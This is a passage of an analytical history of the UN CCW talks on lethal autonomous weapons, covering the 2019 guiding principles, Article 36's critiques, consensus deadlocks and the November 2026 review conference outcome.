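In the new principle (c), the group affirmed that human-machine interaction "should ensure" that the potential use of these weapons complies with applicable international law, in particular humanitarian law. It added that the interaction "may take various forms" and occur at "various stages of the life cycle". It also listed factors for deciding "the quality and extent" of the interaction, including the operational context and the characteristics of the weapon system as a whole.

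Principle (c) links what people do with a weapon to whether its use is lawful. It does not specify how much they must do, or whether anyone must act close to the time of an attack. It also uses "should", where principle (b) uses "must". In Brehm's extreme case, a person turns on a weapon without knowing what it will strike. That person has interacted with the machine, and so have its designers and testers. Principle (c) would count against such a use only if the use broke existing law, so the question is again whether existing law is enough.

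### Moyes's commentary

The High Contracting Parties adopted the eleven principles, without the word "possible", at their meeting of 13–15 November 2019. The same month, Moyes assessed each principle, mostly negatively, in Article 36's *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019).

He thought principle (a), that humanitarian law continues to apply fully, added nothing because no state had argued otherwise. He also thought it did some harm, because states mentioned only humanitarian law and left out human rights law, which matters when forces use weapons outside hostilities. He suspected that delegations liked the sentence because it was easy to put in a statement.

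He saw some use in principle (b), which says that accountability cannot pass to machines. That might seem obvious, but people on his own side kept forgetting it. Some campaigners argued that autonomous weapons "will not be able to apply the rules on proportionality", as if those rules, which forbid attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm, were addressed to the weapons. Anyone who debates whether machines can follow the rules has already accepted that mistaken premise.

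Moyes called principle (c) "a useful addition", but only as a placeholder for more substantial work. He welcomed the link between interaction and legal compliance, and thought the mention of operational context implied that some of the interaction should happen when people can take that context into account. But a state could interpret "operational context" to mean a specific operation or something as broad as "the system will be used at sea".

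Critics of autonomous weapons often warn of an "accountability gap" in which nobody answers for a machine's mistakes. In his comments on principle (d), Moyes accepted its implication that such gaps come from how people organise their forces and are not inherent in a technology. He was more worried about a commander who remains formally accountable for a weapon but is not reasonably responsible for what it does, because the armed forces have authorised it to operate with too much freedom. He feared that institutions would get used to this over time and, even with a chain of command, spread responsibility and accountability so widely that neither fell on anyone.

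Moyes was harshest about principle (h), under which states should consider using the technologies "in upholding compliance" with humanitarian law. The idea came mainly from the United States. Moyes granted that a new weapon might put civilians at less risk than an older one, and would have accepted a sentence that said so. But he rejected the suggestion that soldiers need better technology to obey the law, because they can always comply by calling off an attack. He also noted that the states promoting this wording did not admit to any current compliance problem that the technology would solve.

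In principle (k), the group called the CCW "an appropriate framework" for the issue. Moyes pointed out that it had not written "appropriate forum", but the difference in wording is slight, since in 2018 the group had called the convention "an ideal platform" for these discussions. Moyes also doubted that the convention's way of working could produce a meaningful result, and he found it fitting that the list ended with this self-endorsement, "on a flat note of insecurity".

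### Were the principles progress?

The disagreement was partly about the status of the principles. Moyes stressed that they were meant to guide further work and were not its product. The wording supports him, because the opening paragraph refers to the group's "continued work" and principles (i) and (j) refer to "potential policy measures" still to come.

France and Germany nevertheless issued the eleven principles as the political declaration they had promised since 2017, through the Alliance for Multilateralism, a diplomatic initiative they promoted. Human Rights Watch (2020) dated the declaration to September 2019 and considered such declarations insufficient. In Moyes's view, the new label let the two governments say they had kept their promise while the content stayed the same. The declaration's introduction did add a call to develop "an effective and comprehensive normative and operational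 framework", which went beyond the August report, where the group had left open whether to include "development". But the 2018 proposal for a declaration had included the necessity of human control, whereas the Alliance asked that future weapons be grounded in international law and "state-control", which a government can have over a weapon even if no person controls its individual strikes.

Others judged the result more favourably. The ICRC welcomed the new principle and the report's human-centred approach, while repeating that its main concern was the loss of human control over the use of force. SIPRI treated principle (c) as a sign of the group's growing attention to human control. That reading is plausible, because none of the ten principles of 2018 had connected the way people interact with a weapon to the legality of its use, and even Moyes counted that connection as a gain. SIPRI also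 credited the 2018 principles with prompting the five agenda items of 2019. This overstates their influence, because four of the items had been on the agenda before the group wrote any principles. Only the item on challenges to humanitarian law was new, and Gjorgjinski had taken it from the principles' opening paragraph.

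## Why did campaigners lose patience with talks run by consensus?

Each November the High Contracting Parties decided the expert group's mandate, which set what the group could do the following year and for how many days. It mattered more than the wording of any one principle. The existing mandate did not allow the group to negotiate a treaty, and any state could block a change. If the parties could not agree on a mandate, the talks would stop. This worried supporters of a treaty more than its opponents, which gave the opponents more bargaining power.

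In 2017 the parties readily agreed to the group's recommendation of ten days of meetings in 2018 under the same mandate. The Campaign wanted them to move to a negotiating mandate at the end of 2018. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons concludes its work for 2017* (2017), some supporters of a ban would have accepted the Franco-German political declaration as an interim step if it clearly led to binding rules soon.

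### August 2018

At the August session, Austria, Brazil and Chile submitted a working paper proposing that the group start work on a treaty to keep the selection and attack of targets under meaningful human control.

On Wednesday 29 August the Non-Aligned Movement, the African Group, Austria, Brazil and Mexico called for negotiations to begin the next year. The United States and Russia said they would reject such a mandate, as Acheson (2018) reported in *New law needed now*. On Thursday delegations turned to the draft conclusions, and Acheson's *Effectuating our intention* (2018) says some proposed so many changes that they practically rewrote the document. Friday's meeting overran by eight hours and ended at about 1:10 a.m. on Saturday, according to ICT4Peace (2018), a foundation that observed the session. By then the group had dropped both the proposed treaty mandate and the weaker option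 of a political declaration. It recommended ten more days of talks in 2019 under the existing mandate.

In *Mind the downward spiral*, Acheson (2018) named Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States as the states that blocked anything more, on the grounds that action was "premature". Boulanin, Davis and Verbruggen list the same five in a SIPRI yearbook chapter, *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and lethal autonomous weapon systems*, but they cite Acheson, and the official report names no states. Russia and the United States wanted a working definition and a shared understanding of the problem before any negotiation. Other states were also reluctant. UNA-UK's *Minority of states block progress on regulating killer robots* quotes the United Kingdom as "not prepared to move to a negotiating mandate", and Boulanin and colleagues add that a number of states had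 not yet settled their own position.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Majority call to negotiate a new treaty* claims that most of the 88 participating states proposed starting negotiations in 2019. Only 28 states had individually called for a ban by the end of that year, and three of them had not joined the convention. The claim is plausible if the Non-Aligned Movement's request for a treaty counts as support from every member. However, a bloc's statement is weaker evidence than a government's own position of what that government would accept in a negotiation.

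Treaty supporters also used the consensus rule that night. Brazil, Chile, Costa Rica, Cuba, Ecuador and Mexico refused to accept guiding principles that mentioned the "benefits" of autonomous weapons, and the word stayed out, although a milder principle about using the technology to uphold the law remained. Austria and Costa Rica also wanted the principles to mention human rights law, but the United States and Russia argued that it did not necessarily apply. The opening paragraph of the principles mentions ethics but not human rights. Because any state could keep words out of a text, the rule helped states that wanted nothing new much more than those that wanted a treaty.

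### Seven days, then two more years

The yearly meeting of 21–23 November 2018 cut the proposed ten days of talks to seven. In a statement published by Human Rights Watch (2018), the Campaign had asked for at least four weeks, with a new protocol as the goal. None of the states present objected to continuing the talks, and most wanted ten days, but Russia insisted on seven. The meeting ended at 11:55 p.m. on the Friday, according to Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Fragile diplomatic talks on killer robots limp forward* (2018).

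Gjorgjinski's informal consultations added three days in 2019, so that SIPRI counted ten in all, but Russia skipped them.

In November 2019 the parties gave the group two more years, with ten days of meetings in 2020 and between ten and twenty in 2021. They asked it for recommendations on the "clarification, consideration and development" of aspects of a "normative and operational framework". Supporters of new rules had secured the word "development", which the August report had left undecided. But the recommendations still needed consensus, and a "framework" did not have to be a treaty.

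The parties negotiated this outcome in private. Acheson (2019), in *The CCW is still standing, but to what end*, called the decision unprecedented and described delegates crowding into small rooms without interpreters while the plenary hall stood empty. Moyes and Minor were on the Campaign's delegation list for that week, published by Wareham, but observers could not enter those rooms. The rules allowed private negotiation, but an organisation that could influence the talks only by persuading delegates lost its chance to respond just when they were choosing the wording.

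### Two kinds of frustration

On 13 November 2017, the first day of the first formal session, the Campaign raised the possibility of leaving the talks. Wareham wrote in a newsletter article, *The urgent need to retain human control of weapon systems*, that if the CCW could not produce a ban, "it may be time to leave this inconclusive talk shop". She also asked for at least four weeks of meetings in 2018, so the remark was more a warning than a plan. After the November 2018 meeting, she thought it "ever more likely" that concerned states would look for another route.

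Wareham told delegates that by the end of the March 2019 session the Campaign's faith in the forum was "rapidly dissipating" (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, *Statement to the Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts*, 2019). She described a rising concern that military powers were using the talks to placate civil society and distract the public. Her evidence was that the states opposing a treaty were also investing in weapons with less human control. That is a reason for suspicion but does not prove bad faith, because a government that sincerely thought such weapons lawful and useful would also invest in them and oppose a treaty.

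Article 36 was more patient in its own statements. On 22 November 2017 Brehm, speaking for Article 36 (2017), urged the parties to confirm the mandate and pay for an early meeting in 2018. She suggested that the group use it for a focused discussion of the characteristics of the necessary human control. A year later Article 36 (2018) praised the group's "constructive mode of work" but regretted that it had not been "more ambitious in terms of the political way forward". It asked for the same discussion again, now with concrete proposals for a legal response.

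In both statements, Article 36 also told the parties that committed states should draw up their own political declaration on the use of explosive weapons in towns and cities, so its patience over autonomous weapons did not come from loyalty to the CCW. Austria and Ireland began work on such a declaration outside the convention in late 2019.

By November 2019 Article 36 had a more exact account of the problem. *A structure for regulating 'autonomy' in weapons systems* (2019) argued that a consistent approach to autonomous weapons required political choices that could not win consensus "under the prevailing interpretation of CCW rules". Article 36 therefore proposed to stop seeking everyone's agreement on the structure. Its priority for 2020 was for "a sufficient group" of states, international organisations and campaigners to adopt the combination of prohibitions and duties, so that they could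 "speak the same policy language".

The Campaign wanted a different mandate, whereas Article 36 was more concerned, with good reason, that treaty supporters did not agree on what the treaty should contain. China counted as a supporter of a ban, but it wanted to ban only the use of weapons that nobody could switch off, while Austria wanted human control over a much wider range of weapons. If the Campaign had won its negotiating mandate in 2018, supporters would have started negotiations without agreeing on what to ban. But a common structure would not have removed any state's veto, and Article 36 did not explain how a like-minded group would get from shared language to a treaty, inside the CCW or elsewhere.

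### The case for staying

The main argument for the CCW was that the leading military powers took part in it. The United Kingdom went further and said that law made without certain military states would be unwelcome. In their 2018 report, the states also praised the balance the convention seeks between humanitarian concerns and military necessity, and its "modular and evolutionary character", which lets them add a protocol without reopening the whole convention.

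Campaigners cited earlier treaties as precedents. In the 1990s the CCW had tightened its rules on landmines without banning anti-personnel mines, so a group of states negotiated the Mine Ban Treaty outside it. States later negotiated a ban on cluster munitions outside the CCW as well, and one on nuclear weapons through the UN General Assembly. Russia, China and the United States did not join the Mine Ban Treaty, but Wareham argued in 2017 that a ban creates a stigma that influences even states that don't join.

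The precedents are only partly reassuring, because many countries used mines, so a mine treaty could protect people even without the largest powers, whereas a treaty on autonomous weapons might initially miss many of the states developing them. But including those states in the talks helps produce law only if they might eventually agree to it. In November 2018 the Campaign reported that Russia, Israel, Australia, South Korea and the United States could not support negotiating a treaty in the CCW "or any other process". Attending did at least oblige them to explain their positions in public, and Article 36 used such explanations from its own government.

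### What the United Kingdom had already said

Article 36's briefing *Shifting definitions* (July 2018) deals with the British definition of an autonomous weapon. The Ministry of Defence had reserved the term for machines "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction", which it did not expect in the foreseeable future. Its assurance that it had no plans to acquire such weapons therefore ruled out very little. A House of Lords committee had already urged the government to align the definition with those of other countries.

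In May 2018 the ministry published a concept note on combining people and machines. An annex kept the official definition but added that autonomy could also be relative, describing a system's capability to accomplish a given task. Article 36 thought this would let officials discuss, function by function, how to balance software against direct human control without admitting that the definition was wrong. It advised them not to rush into a new definition and to spell out the control people must keep over the choice of targets at particular places and times. It also asked them to support a negotiating mandate in Geneva.

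In August, the United Kingdom brought a working paper on human control to the session, and UNA-UK reported that delegates treated it as a starting point on the subject. But the United Kingdom refused the negotiating mandate that same week.

Moyes returned to the subject in March 2020. In *From "pink eyed terminators" to a clear-eyed response* (Moyes, 2020), he collected what British delegates had said in the CCW and found most of the material for a set of rules:

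- People can exercise control by limiting the target profile, the area and duration of operation, and the number of times the weapon applies force.
- Designers and trainers should make sure that operators understand how the system functions.
- Different surroundings may call for different limits.

This is close to the duties in Article 36's own proposal. But the British delegation always added that existing law was sufficient and that states should resist calls for more, and Moyes thought other delegations missed the useful content because of this message. The United Kingdom also cited disagreement among states as a sign that new law was impossible, and Moyes replied that the same disagreement showed that existing law was unclear. If British lawyers believed that a commander must set the area and duration of an attack, and other governments read the law differently, then the law did not settle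 the point.

Moyes had the stronger argument on whether the law was clear, but he did not answer the British point about feasibility, since states can need a new rule and still be unable to agree on one. His immediate request was therefore only that the United Kingdom gather its views in one place under guiding principle (c), on human-machine interaction. At the September session the United Kingdom still preferred the term "human–machine teaming" to "human control", but that November, according to Bruun, it submitted an expert paper on the human role in autonomous warfare.

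### The session of September 2020

In 2020 states first had to agree on how to meet during the pandemic. Most, including France and the United States, were willing to meet online or in a hybrid format. Pakistan, Russia, South Africa and Venezuela objected that some delegations lacked the technology and that time zones made remote meetings unfair, and Russia wanted to postpone the meetings until delegates could attend in person. Bruun suggests that some states, Russia in particular, may have exploited the dispute to stall the talks. That motive cannot explain all the objections, since Pakistan and Venezuela were long-standing supporters of a ban. The states eventually agreed to a hybrid session, which Russia did not attend.

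In her statement on the last day, Minor applied the approach of November 2019. She took positions that states had expressed during the week or in written commentaries and assigned each to a part of Article 36's structure:

| What some states had said | Where it fits in Article 36's proposal |
|---|---|
| Machines should not make life-and-death "decisions"; types of target could be restricted | Ban on targeting people |
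| Users must understand how a weapon will function; weapons that "evolve" are a concern | Ban on systems too complex to control |
| Limits on time, area, context and target profiles | Duties for all remaining systems |

Minor acknowledged that the group as a whole might not share these positions, but said the states that did could develop them together, for example in "collectively endorsed submissions". This was a practical way around the consensus rule, because a joint paper needs only the consent of the states that sign it. It also has official standing in the talks, unlike a campaigner's paper. Minor also asked states not to narrow the range of weapons under discussion, and warned them against relying on technical fixes that were sometimes "merely imagined".

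The third row had the broadest support. Bruun lists Austria, Brazil, France, Germany, Switzerland, the United States and the Non-Aligned Movement among those suggesting such measures, including limits on time and place. But they disagreed about whether to make the measures law. Austria, Chile and Costa Rica thought it was time to negotiate a treaty, while France, India, Israel, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States did not. Minor had identified real common ground, but several of the governments that shared it wanted to keep the measures voluntary or national. The day after the session closed, Austria's foreign minister invited all states to a meeting in Vienna in 2021, outside the CCW.

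### From 2021 to the 2026 review conference

By then, the Campaign was using a structure similar to Article 36's. *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, which the Campaign had launched in November 2019, set out that structure.

The two-year mandate ended in December 2021 without a recommendation on what should come next. UNA-UK blamed a small number of states, including India, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The talks continued under later mandates. Le Poidevin reported on 4 September 2026 that an agreement was in doubt (*Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, 2026). The group adopted a report that month, but Løvold called it "heavily watered-down" (*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, 2026). Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that favours a treaty.

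Support for negotiations had meanwhile grown well beyond the 22 states that wanted a ban in 2017. According to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of reporting by the Guardian, a coalition of 50 states proposed in October 2026 to hold 25 days of negotiations in 2027, leading to a draft protocol that year. The coalition included France and Germany, which had thought a ban premature in 2017. The summary also gives an ICRC count of more than 70 states in favour of starting negotiations. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* puts the number at 98 at the midpoint of the review conference in November, though supporting an instrument in principle is a weaker commitment than backing a timetable.

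The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, and Russia delayed it on the first day by objecting to the agenda. The United States proposed five years of discussion on non-binding guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). Løvold reported that a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but on the last night its supporters gave up one element after another. At about two on Saturday morning, the text still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been deleted.

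ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that it might be seen as falling short. Negotiators told NPR that the deal was better than nothing and showed that UN disarmament diplomacy could still work. Løvold concluded that states serious about binding rules would have to pursue them elsewhere. The parties now have until 2028 to draw up "an instrument" whose legal status they have not settled, and any one of them can still block it.
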